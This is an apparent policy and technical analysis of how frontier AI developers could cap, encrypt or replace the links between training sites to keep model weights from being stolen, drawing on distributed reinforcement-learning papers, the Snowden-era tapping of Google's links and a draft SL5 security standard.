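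A thief could also hide stolen data in the rollouts. INTELLECT-2 had a partial defense because its organizers didn't trust the contributors. Each machine recorded a fingerprint of the model's internal calculations every 32 tokens, and trusted validators recomputed a random sample. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, and recording the fingerprints slowed generation by about 1%. These checks can show that someone used the wrong model, but the developer would need seeded reruns like those of Rinberg and colleagues to limit how much data a thief could hide while using the right one.

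### What else travels with the text

The training site may also need the generating model's probability for each token. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores this probability with the rollout, because recalculating it later in the training software may give a different number. Sending it adds 4 bytes per token, which doubles the traffic. Jaghouar and colleagues instead recalculated the probabilities at the training site, because those from the generating software were numerically unstable.

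Mixture-of-experts models can add far more data to the traffic between sites, because many systems record which experts each token used so that the training site can repeat those choices. Otherwise, a tiny numerical difference between the two sites can send a token to a different expert, which makes training less stable. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes repeating the expert choices as the most important change for keeping reinforcement learning stable in such models.

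*EPIC* (2026) gives the size of these records:

bytes = tokens × expert layers × experts per token × bytes per choice

Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, has 48 such layers and uses eight experts in each. Recording its choices therefore takes 384 bytes per token at one byte per choice, or 1,536 at four, while the token itself takes only 4. With the same number of choices per token, the generating site in the example would send about 39 terabytes a day at one byte per choice, and its copy time would fall from five days to 74 minutes. At four bytes per choice, it would send more than the 144 terabytes of full weights going the other way. A developer who wants a tight cap would have to compress these records heavily or find another way to keep training stable.

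Images are another problem. A one-megabyte screenshot takes up as much space as 250,000 tokens, and an agent that operates a computer through its screen might need a new one after every action. The training site already has any images that came with the tasks, but these screenshots would have to be sent to it.

Agents also produce long transcripts, which include the results of their commands as well as the model's own words. The developer can keep some of this data off the capped connection by running the agent's working environment elsewhere. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, used this setup for its model Composer 2, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Files and screenshots could then go directly from the environment to the training site. The model's commands would still have to leave the generating site, and an environment with internet access would give a thief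 another way to get the weights out. Cursor sends its environments' internet traffic through a proxy that restricts what they can request.

Generating sites can also reduce traffic by discarding some rollouts before sending them. INTELLECT-2 and Miles can drop a group of rollouts that all received the same score, because such a group provides no training signal for GRPO.

### Sending only the weights that changed

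Several teams have found ways to send less weight data from the training site. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of a model's 16-bit weights stay exactly the same after a step of reinforcement learning.

This happens because the training site keeps a precise 32-bit copy in which nearly every weight changes, while the generating sites use a 16-bit copy that rounds away very small changes. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its 16-bit value changes, and a typical step moves it by about 0.000003. Even if every step went in the same direction, the 16-bit value might take several hundred steps to change. The training site can therefore send only the positions and new values of the weights whose 16-bit values changed, and the generating sites end up with exactly the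 right 16-bit model.

The method doesn't help when sites exchange gradients at every step, as in ordinary pretraining, because almost every number in a gradient is nonzero.

| Source | Weights in the model | Full copy | One update | How the figure was obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion | 14 gigabytes | 108 megabytes | Live runs over the public internet |
| Jiang and colleagues | 120 billion | 247 gigabytes | 5.8 gigabytes | Test between two Amazon cloud regions, with 3% of weights changed artificially |
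| Hu and colleagues | 671 billion | 1,342 gigabytes | 31 gigabytes | Calculation, before further compression |
| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | 1.04 trillion | About 2 terabytes at 16 bits | "A handful of gigabytes" | Production run with generating clusters in the US and Europe |

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues report that a full trillion-weight checkpoint takes 87.5 minutes to move between the same two regions.

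How the updates are delivered also affects the cap. Jiang and colleagues note that if every machine at the generating site downloads its own copy, traffic into the site grows with the number of machines. A relay inside the site can instead receive one copy and pass it on. Cursor's training cluster uploaded the weight changes to shared cloud storage, and each generating cluster downloaded them from there. A thief who had the starting weights could use these changes to rebuild the current model, as with recorded updates from a synchronization link. Composer 2 began from the public Kimi K2.5 weights, but those would not have been enough, because Cursor pretrained the model further before reinforcement learning.

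Hu and colleagues estimate that lossless encoding can shrink an update to as little as about 1% of a full copy, or 20 gigabytes for the trillion-weight model. They also found that 0.07% of weights changed per step in an 8-bit format, compared with 0.6% in a 16-bit format. At about 3 bytes per change, an 8-bit update would be roughly 2 gigabytes. The next table applies these figures to the example, with weight changes sent after every five-minute step.

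| What the site sends | Terabytes a day | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time if the thief makes the weights 16 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating site: rollouts, compressed | 0.04 | 50 days | 3.1 days |
| Generating site: rollouts, uncompressed | 0.4 | 5 days | 7.5 hours |
| Generating site: rollouts and one-byte expert choices | 39 | 74 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Training site: full weights every four steps | 144 | 20 minutes | 75 seconds |
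| Training site: changes to 16-bit weights | 5.8 | 8.3 hours | 31 minutes |
| Training site: changes to 8-bit weights | 0.6 | 3.5 days | 5.2 hours |

Returning expert choices can therefore make a generating site send more data than a training site, reversing the usual pattern. In this example, the generating site sends almost seven times as much as a training site that sends only changes to 16-bit weights.

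A developer can reduce the traffic further by leaving the main model unchanged and training an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Li, Ju and Voigt (2026), in *Train High, Ship Low*, did this with a model of 1.7 billion weights and a 139.5-megabyte adapter. Their training site sent a compressed gradient, and the generating sites repeated the optimizer's calculation to get the same adapter. Updates were as small as 1.6% of the adapter's size. The model solved 81.6% of logic puzzles within four attempts, compared with 83.2% when the training site sent the whole adapter.

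At that rate, a link would need about 1,500 updates to carry the main model, or just over five days with five-minute steps. This is promising for a cap, but the tests used very small models, and an adapter may be too limited for some kinds of training. The cap also wouldn't protect the adapter itself.

If the updating is too much work for one site, the sites that share it need a synchronization link again. Miahi and Belilovsky also combined their method with DiLoCo, so that several training sites exchanged updates every eight steps. For a model with 7 billion weights, each exchange shrank from 30.5 gigabytes to 1.77 gigabytes. A link limited to that rate could still carry a full 16-bit copy of the weights in about 64 steps.

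### How old can a generating site's weights be?

The developer could also allow more time for each copy by sending new weights less often, but the rollouts would then come from an older version of the model. Epoch AI reports that generating sites are often two to five steps behind. INTELLECT-2 ran two rounds behind, and in an earlier test with a 1.5-billion-weight model, a delay of up to four rounds made no visible difference. These counts are not all comparable, because each INTELLECT-2 round contained eight updates to the weights.

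Short delays seem to do little harm. *DORA* (2026) compares rollouts from the current model with those from the model one step earlier. The older rollouts had taken longer to generate and tended to involve harder problems, but on problems of similar difficulty the two groups did equally well. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommended maximum delay of eight steps.

Longer delays need changes to the training method. *GAC* (2026) reports that one model with 8 billion weights scored 4 to 5 points lower when existing methods trained it on rollouts 16 steps old instead of fresh ones. With a corrected method, it scored 53.7% on the old rollouts, against 53.8% with fresh rollouts. At 32 steps, ordinary GRPO collapsed, but the corrected method remained stable.

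The safe delay also depends on how much the model changes at each step. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained models with 1 and 3 billion weights and varied both the learning rate and the number of steps between weight deliveries. The largest safe learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the interval between deliveries, so doubling the interval roughly halved it. Some unstable runs improved for a long time before they collapsed, so a short test can make a long interval look safer than it is.

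A tight cap adds to the delay. If an update takes the whole interval between updates to send, it arrives just as the next one is ready, so the generating site works with weights that are between one and two intervals old. With deliveries every four steps, the weights would be four to eight steps old when the site started a rollout. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) describes how the delay grows while the model generates a rollout and while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Software such as Miles discards rollouts that are too old, which wastes the computing that produced them.

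These limits rule out a 30-day copy time for the training site in the example. Even if every update stayed 100 times smaller than the model, the site could send one only every 7.2 hours, or every 86 steps. In practice, the updates would be larger, because more weights would change over such a long interval. Weights that arrived by courier once a day would be at least 288 steps old.

### How much training works this way?

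Composer 2 is the clearest public example of a large production model trained this way. Its training job used chips in three regions, and a partner company, Fireworks AI, ran the generating clusters. INTELLECT-2 was the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run as of December 2025, according to Epoch AI, but Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, centrally.

Newer work suggests growing interest. Jiang and colleagues, some of them at NVIDIA, released their software for trillion-weight models in October 2026, and Miles supports separate groups of chips for generating and training. Neither shows how often developers place those groups at different sites, and no one has published the share of frontier training done this way.

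Reinforcement learning also doesn't remove the need for pretraining, which Rahman describes as the phase that requires the most communication. A developer that pretrains across several sites would still need a fast synchronization link during pretraining and could tighten the caps only afterward.

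## What can protect a link that is neither capped nor inspected?

A developer that can't usefully cap or inspect a synchronization link has two options. It can encrypt all the traffic and guard the connected sites as if they were one, or it can give up the link and have couriers carry updates on storage drives. Encryption keeps training fast and prevents anyone who taps the fiber from reading the traffic, but it does little against an intruder inside a site. Using couriers removes the link as a fast way to steal the weights, but the sites could then exchange updates only every few hours or days, far less often than in any of the large low-communication runs.

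### How link encryption works

An inline encryptor is a device at the edge of a site that scrambles all outgoing data and unscrambles all incoming data. A matching device at the far end has the same secret key. A common method is AES-256-GCM, which uses a 256-bit key. The sender numbers each block of data and uses the key to turn that number into a string of random-looking bits. It then flips every data bit that lines up with a 1 in the string. If the data is 1011 and the string is 0110, the encryptor sends 1101. The receiver generates the same string and flips the same bits back. The sender also adds a short tag calculated from the encrypted data and the key, so the receiver can detect and discard anything altered on the way.

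Encryption can protect such a link, because someone who taps the fiber or controls a router between the two encryptors gets only encrypted data. If the developer also caps every other connection out of both sites, outsiders have no fast connection they can read. The US nuclear weapons laboratories already rely on encrypted tunnels when they train models together, although those models are small.

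### The tapping of Google's links

The best-known attack on links between data centers became public in October 2013. The Tico Times' *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), a reprint of a Washington Post story, describes MUSCULAR, a program in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copied entire data flows from the fiber between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. The story drew on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, one of which listed about 181 million new records in 30 days.

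Both companies guarded their buildings heavily and had reportedly bought or leased thousands of miles of fiber for their own use, so insiders thought traffic between the buildings was safe. A leaked NSA sketch marked the place where the public internet met Google's internal network with a smiley face and a note saying encryption was "added and removed here!"

GCHQ kept three to five days of traffic in a buffer, while NSA software decoded the companies' internal data formats and picked out what the agency wanted. In the trillion-weight example, storing three days of ordinary synchronization traffic would take 105 petabytes, counting both directions. At Covenant-72B's settings, five days of traffic would take only 80 terabytes.

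The NSA disputed parts of the story. Its director said the agency was not authorized to access companies' data centers, and a spokeswoman denied that it collected vast quantities of Americans' data this way. But the Los Angeles Times' *NSA reportedly collecting data secretly from Google, Yahoo* (2013) points out that the documents described the lines between data centers, not the data centers.

Google's chief legal officer said the company was "outraged", according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013). Google was already encrypting its links by then. HeraldNet's *Google tries to thwart Internet spying* reports that the company approved the work in 2012 and sped it up in June 2013, after Snowden's first disclosures. iTnews' *Google blocks NSA by encrypting data on fibre links* reports that, soon after the October story, a Google security engineer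 wrote that the company now encrypted all the traffic shown in the leaked slides. Google officially announced in March 2014 that it encrypted data moving between its servers, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014).

The episode is strong evidence that private fiber does not keep data secret from an intelligence agency. It also suggests that a large company can encrypt its links within about two years. Encrypting training links today is a bigger job because they carry much more data.

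### How fast are certified encryptors?

Governments and other cautious buyers want encryptors that an independent body has tested. The draft SL5 standard specifies at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for cryptographic equipment. Level 2 requires that tampering leave visible traces, and Level 3 adds defenses such as erasing the keys when someone opens the case. Thiergart and colleagues consider Type 1, the NSA's certification, a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors have access to Type 1 devices.

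Devices with documented certification at either of these grades reach 100 gigabits per second in each direction. Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* describes one with Type 1 certification. Senetas' CN Series reaches the same speed at Level 3, according to sec-certs' *CN Series Encryptors*, a copy of the official certificate data. That certificate was due to expire on November 5, 2026. Senetas' *CN Series Network Encryptors* still lists 100 gigabits per second as the range's top speed.

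Faster Type 1 devices may be close. The NSA certified a 10-gigabit model in October 2023 (General Dynamics Mission Systems, *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A*, 2023). It has also contracted the company to develop a 400-gigabit version (General Dynamics, *GD Mission Systems Receives NSA Contract for High Assurance Ethernet Encryptor*, 2022). The company's *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* now advertises that version, with up to two modules per unit, but does not describe it as NSA-certified.

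Optical equipment is already faster. Some makers build encryption into the modem that turns electrical signals into light, so the link needs no separate encryption box. One Ciena modem encrypts up to 800 gigabits per second on one channel, but it is validated only at Level 2, according to NIST's *Certificate #4913*. Nokia also has optical equipment validated at Level 2. Gomez's *1.6T quantum safe encryption protecting critical data at scale* describes a newer Ciena model that handles 1.6 terabits per second. NIST's *IUT List* includes that model's encryption modules among products still going through validation.

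The SL5 draft requires two encryptors in series at each end of a link between sites on its wider network, so each 100-gigabit channel needs four. The next table shows how many 100-gigabit encryptors different links would need under this requirement.

| Traffic or link | Speed in each direction | Channels | Encryptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion-weight example, Covenant-72B's settings | 0.73 gigabits per second | 1 | 4 |
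| Trillion-weight example, Streaming DiLoCo | 4 gigabits | 1 | 4 |
| Trillion-weight example, exchange at every step, average rate | 1.6 terabits | 16 | 64 |
| A link with the full capacity of Microsoft's AI network | 400 terabits | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Fastest pair of Meta regions | 48 petabits | 480,000 | 1.9 million |

A developer of frontier models could probably manage 16,000 encryptors. If each were the size of Viasat's device, the 8,000 at each site would fill about 190 standard racks. Reliability would be harder, because if each device failed once every ten years, more than four would fail each day. A secure encryptor should stop all traffic when it fails, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to provide backups for such devices.

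Low-communication training therefore helps encryption more clearly than it helps a cap. At 4 gigabits per second, the SL5 arrangement needs only four boxes, and even the 10-gigabit Type 1 model is fast enough.

A developer can also encrypt the data inside the computers that produce it. If 100,000 chips shared a burst of 400 terabits per second equally, each would encrypt only 4 gigabits per second. Cloud customers can already encrypt traffic between machines in a training job. AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job* describes the option and explains that this traffic usually includes information about the model, such as its weights.

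Encrypting data in the chips also protects it from compromised switches inside the site, but it puts keys in thousands of computers that run complicated software. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips to store the keys where their host computers can't reach them. They warn that current chips fall short. The memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, depends on a secure area in the host's processor, and commercial designs generally don't try to stop physical attacks. The SL5 draft calls for encryption both in the chips and at the edge of the site.

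### What encryption leaves open

Stealing a key is usually easier than breaking a good cipher. HeraldNet's account of the Snowden documents lists several ways around encryption, including obtaining keys, weakening standards and breaking into the computers at either end. Gomez says that Ciena's equipment can change its keys every second, which limits what one stolen key reveals. At 1.6 terabits per second, one second of traffic is still 200 gigabytes, a tenth of an update in the trillion-weight example. Changing keys also doesn't stop an attacker who controls the encryptor, because that attacker gets every new key.

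An attacker can also record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. Experts worry most about the key exchange, in which two devices agree on a key, because a large quantum computer could break the older methods. AES-256 itself should hold up much better. Newer devices offer key exchanges designed to resist quantum computers. The risk is smaller for model weights than for, say, diplomatic secrets, because a model that takes ten years to decrypt will probably be obsolete. But the recording is cheap to store. Where the sites exchange updated weights, an attacker needs to record only one training step, which takes up about 4 terabytes, counting both directions.

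Encryptors can have flaws, so the SL5 draft calls for two from different suppliers. If each had a 5% chance of a flaw that an attacker could exploit, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both had one would be only 0.25%. But the flaws may not be independent. Thales and SafeNet also sell Senetas's CN Series under their own names, so a careless buyer could order from two companies and get the same device twice. The CN Series security documentation mentions OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. If the second device relied on the same library, one bug could affect both. The draft requires different companies to produce the devices, but this doesn't guarantee that the devices share no parts.

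The CN Series certificate covers only version 5.5.0 of the device's software, so a customer who installs an update to fix a bug is no longer running the certified product. Remote management is also a risk. Viasat offers central control of its encryptors through a web interface. Central control is almost unavoidable with thousands of devices, but it gives an attacker a single place to break into. Mandiant has found that intruders who stay hidden longest often do so in equipment at the edge of a network, where encryptors also sit.

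An encryptor also can't distinguish stolen weights from a gradient, but encryption does limit who can read the traffic. If an intruder at site A sends the weights across the link, someone listening to the fiber can't decrypt them, so the intruder needs an accomplice at site B.

Encryption doesn't hide the pattern of packets, so an intruder at one data center could signal to someone watching the fiber by varying the number of packets sent. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that leaking the model this way would take weeks, even over thousands of cables.

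Even without an insider's help, a listener can learn about a training run from the size and timing of its traffic. A 2-terabyte burst every ten seconds suggests a model with a trillion weights and ten-second steps. When the bursts stop, the run has probably ended, which is when the model is most worth stealing. Viasat and Senetas both offer traffic flow security, which is meant to hide such patterns, usually by filling the gaps with dummy data so that the link always looks equally busy. But the dummy data would also hide an extra copy of the weights from anyone measuring traffic outside the encryptors, so the developer would have to count bytes inside the site.

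### The draft SL5 rule for weights

In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues allow an AI company's wider SL5 network, which holds research systems and less sensitive models, to span several sites over encrypted links. Two encryptors in series protect each connection, following an NSA practice called the Rule of Two. The draft does not accept encrypted links for the company's most sensitive models.

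The Weight Enclaves, which are single-building areas, have a stricter rule. No network may connect two of them directly, so any transfer too large for an enclave's cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. The small amount of data that may leave by cable has to run through hardened or alarmed lines outside the secured area. Standard rules for secure government facilities require such lines only for unencrypted traffic, but the SL5 draft requires them for encrypted traffic too.

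The draft is so strict because it is meant to defend against operations equivalent to a thousand highly skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion. If such an attacker broke the encryption on an uncapped synchronization link, the whole model could leak within seconds.

Thiergart and colleagues aren't certain that the rule is necessary. They leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links against nation-states, "even with multiple validated inline encryptors in series". If nobody can, they expect the rule to severely limit or rule out training across distant sites. They ask readers for evidence on the security of such links and for new ways of training under the rule. Contributors include Eric Grosse, who ran security engineering at Google when it encrypted its links, and Rob Joyce, a former NSA cybersecurity director, though neither necessarily agrees with everything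 in the draft.

The wording might allow a few training updates between sites, because each enclave can send a small amount of data into the wider network, which does connect them. A cap that made copying the trillion-weight model take 30 days would allow about 67 gigabytes a day, enough for two updates compressed at Covenant-72B's settings. But each update would cover thousands of training steps instead of 30, and nobody has shown that such heavy compression works over so long an interval. The draft does not discuss this route.

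### Could couriers carry the updates?

An uncompressed update in the trillion-weight example is 2 terabytes and fits on one storage drive. An update for Epoch AI's 72-trillion-weight model would be 144 terabytes and fit on five 30-terabyte drives. Moving 2 terabytes a day averages 185 megabits per second, and a van full of drives could carry far more.

But the extra capacity doesn't help with synchronization. A site has only one update to send at the end of each round, so a second drive adds nothing. Synchronization depends on how often the sites can exchange drives, and the table shows the resulting interval between exchanges (H).

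| Time between exchanges | H with 10-second steps | H with one-minute steps | Exchanges in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 360 | 60 | 2,400 |
| 6 hours | 2,160 | 360 | 400 |
| 12 hours | 4,320 | 720 | 200 |
| 1 day | 8,640 | 1,440 | 100 |
| 1 week | 60,480 | 10,080 | 14 |

If each step takes ten seconds, exchanging once a day means 8,640 steps between exchanges. The longest interval Douillard and colleagues tried was 2,000 steps, less than a quarter of that, with a model of only 150 million weights. Charles and colleagues went up to 300 steps, and Covenant-72B used 30.

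Longer steps would make a daily exchange more plausible. At one minute per step, H would be 1,440, within the range that Douillard and colleagues tested on their small model. But developers can't lengthen steps indefinitely by increasing the batch size. With the 4.8-second steps in Epoch AI's design, a daily exchange would mean 18,000 steps on each site's own data.

Rahman's formula, with the value Rahman uses for a model of 250 billion weights, gives a rough estimate that about 80% of the computing would remain useful at an interval of 8,640 steps, compared with 91% at 50 steps. This assumes that each tenfold increase in the interval reduces the useful share by the same 5 percentage points, which may not be true for such long intervals. It also ignores the time spent transporting the drives.

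Carrying drives by air between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta might take six hours door to door. If the sites trained for a day and then waited for the drives, their chips would sit idle for a fifth of the time. To keep the idle time down to 5%, they would have to train for 114 hours, or about 41,000 steps, between exchanges. A 100-day run would then have only 20 exchanges.

If the sites kept training during the trip, each update would arrive 2,160 steps late. Douillard and colleagues recommended a delay of no more than five steps. Training could conceivably tolerate a much longer delay, but that assumption is untested, as is the long interval.

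Adding sites also multiplies the deliveries. Two sites need two packages per exchange, one in each direction. Four sites sending packages directly to one another need 12, and 23 sites need 506. Sending everything through a central hub would reduce the 506 to 44, but each update would then make two trips.

Reinforcement learning may be a better fit. Thiergart and colleagues offer a "speculative example" in which several sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media. Steps in reinforcement learning can take minutes, and if each took five, a daily exchange would happen every 288 steps. If each site generated rollouts with its own copy of the model, the rollouts would also be fresh, because the site wouldn't have to wait for new weights. But when Miahi and Belilovsky combined reinforcement learning with DiLoCo, they exchanged updates every eight steps, 36 times as often. Charles and colleagues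 did test an interval of 300 steps, but only in pretraining.

### Training separately and merging at the end

In the most extreme version, the sites never exchange anything during training, and the developer merges their models at the end. The simplest way to merge them is to average the weights, but this can fail badly if the models have diverged. Suppose a network has two neurons, one that detects questions and one that detects dates. A copy with the same neurons in the opposite order works equally well, but averaging the two copies' weights gives two neurons that each partly detect both questions and dates.

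Copies that start from the same weights are less likely to be reordered like this, but they still drift. Google and Acker et al. saw signs of drift even when the copies exchanged updates every 24 to 100 steps.

A developer could instead keep both models and average their predictions. This works however far the weights have drifted apart, but running two models takes twice as much compute as running one. Each model has also trained on only half of the data, so the developer doesn't get a single model that has trained on all of it.

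Another approach is to train a different specialist model at each site, such as one on code and another on scientific text. The developer could then combine them as experts in a mixture-of-experts model, which would need more training in one building to learn which expert to use for which text. This would suit the SL5 rule because each specialist model would have to travel only once. But the DiLoCo experiments don't test this approach, so they don't measure how much it would reduce quality at frontier scale. Each specialist model would also be valuable in its own right, and a courier would have to carry all of its weights.

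### Are couriers safer than a cable?

An encrypted drive depends on much the same cryptography as an encrypted link. Its main advantage over a link is that an attacker has to reach it in person, and each trip exposes only one update. A missing drive is also easier to notice than a tap on a cable, which may leave no trace. But a thief could copy the drive and put it back. Copying 2 terabytes at 2 gigabytes per second takes about 17 minutes, which is easy to hide in a six-hour trip. The copy would be useless without the key, so the developer should never send the key with the drive.

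The risk of transporting a drive also depends on what it contains. A thief who decrypted an outer gradient would still need the earlier weights, but a drive used to restore a failed site has to contain the full weights, so moving it is much riskier.

The bigger risk may be inside the buildings. If a site never allows drives to leave, guards who find one on its way out know something is wrong. Daily shipments remove that warning sign because they make it normal for drives to leave. An insider could swap the approved drive for another or hide data in its unused space. A 30-terabyte drive carrying a 2-terabyte update has room for 14 copies of the model.

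Smaller drives and strict checks would help. Inspectors would have hours to examine a drive, compared with seconds on a link, but they still couldn't easily confirm that an update was genuine, because that would mean rerunning the training. Thiergart and colleagues would require at least two authorized people in the secured area at all times, and two people to approve important operations on the weights. These rules make theft harder for one insider but not for two who work together.

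Drives can also bring malicious software into an otherwise isolated building. The NIST catalog that the SL5 draft builds on lists portable storage as one way this can happen, and recommends inspecting equipment for tampering after it has left a controlled area. The draft itself calls only for "appropriate physical safeguards" for drives in transit. It has no separate section on protecting storage media, but it is an early version that leaves many established government requirements to later revisions.

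Couriers could carry encryption keys between data centers instead of training updates. General Dynamics Mission Systems' newer encryptors can use pre-placed keys, which the operator installs at both ends in advance. The devices then don't have to agree on a key over the link, so an attacker with a quantum computer has no key exchange to break.

A developer who distrusted AES itself could use a one-time pad, a list of random bits as long as the data. If the pad is truly random and secret, and the sender never reuses any of it, no computer can decrypt the data without it. With Covenant-72B's settings, the pads for a 100-day run of the trillion-weight example would take up 1.6 petabytes, or 54 drives of 30 terabytes, at each site. Ordinary synchronization would need almost 117,000 of these drives per site. The couriers could deliver the pads before training began, when the drives would contain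 nothing about the model, and the sites could then exchange updates every five minutes. An intruder at either site could still steal the weights before they were encrypted.
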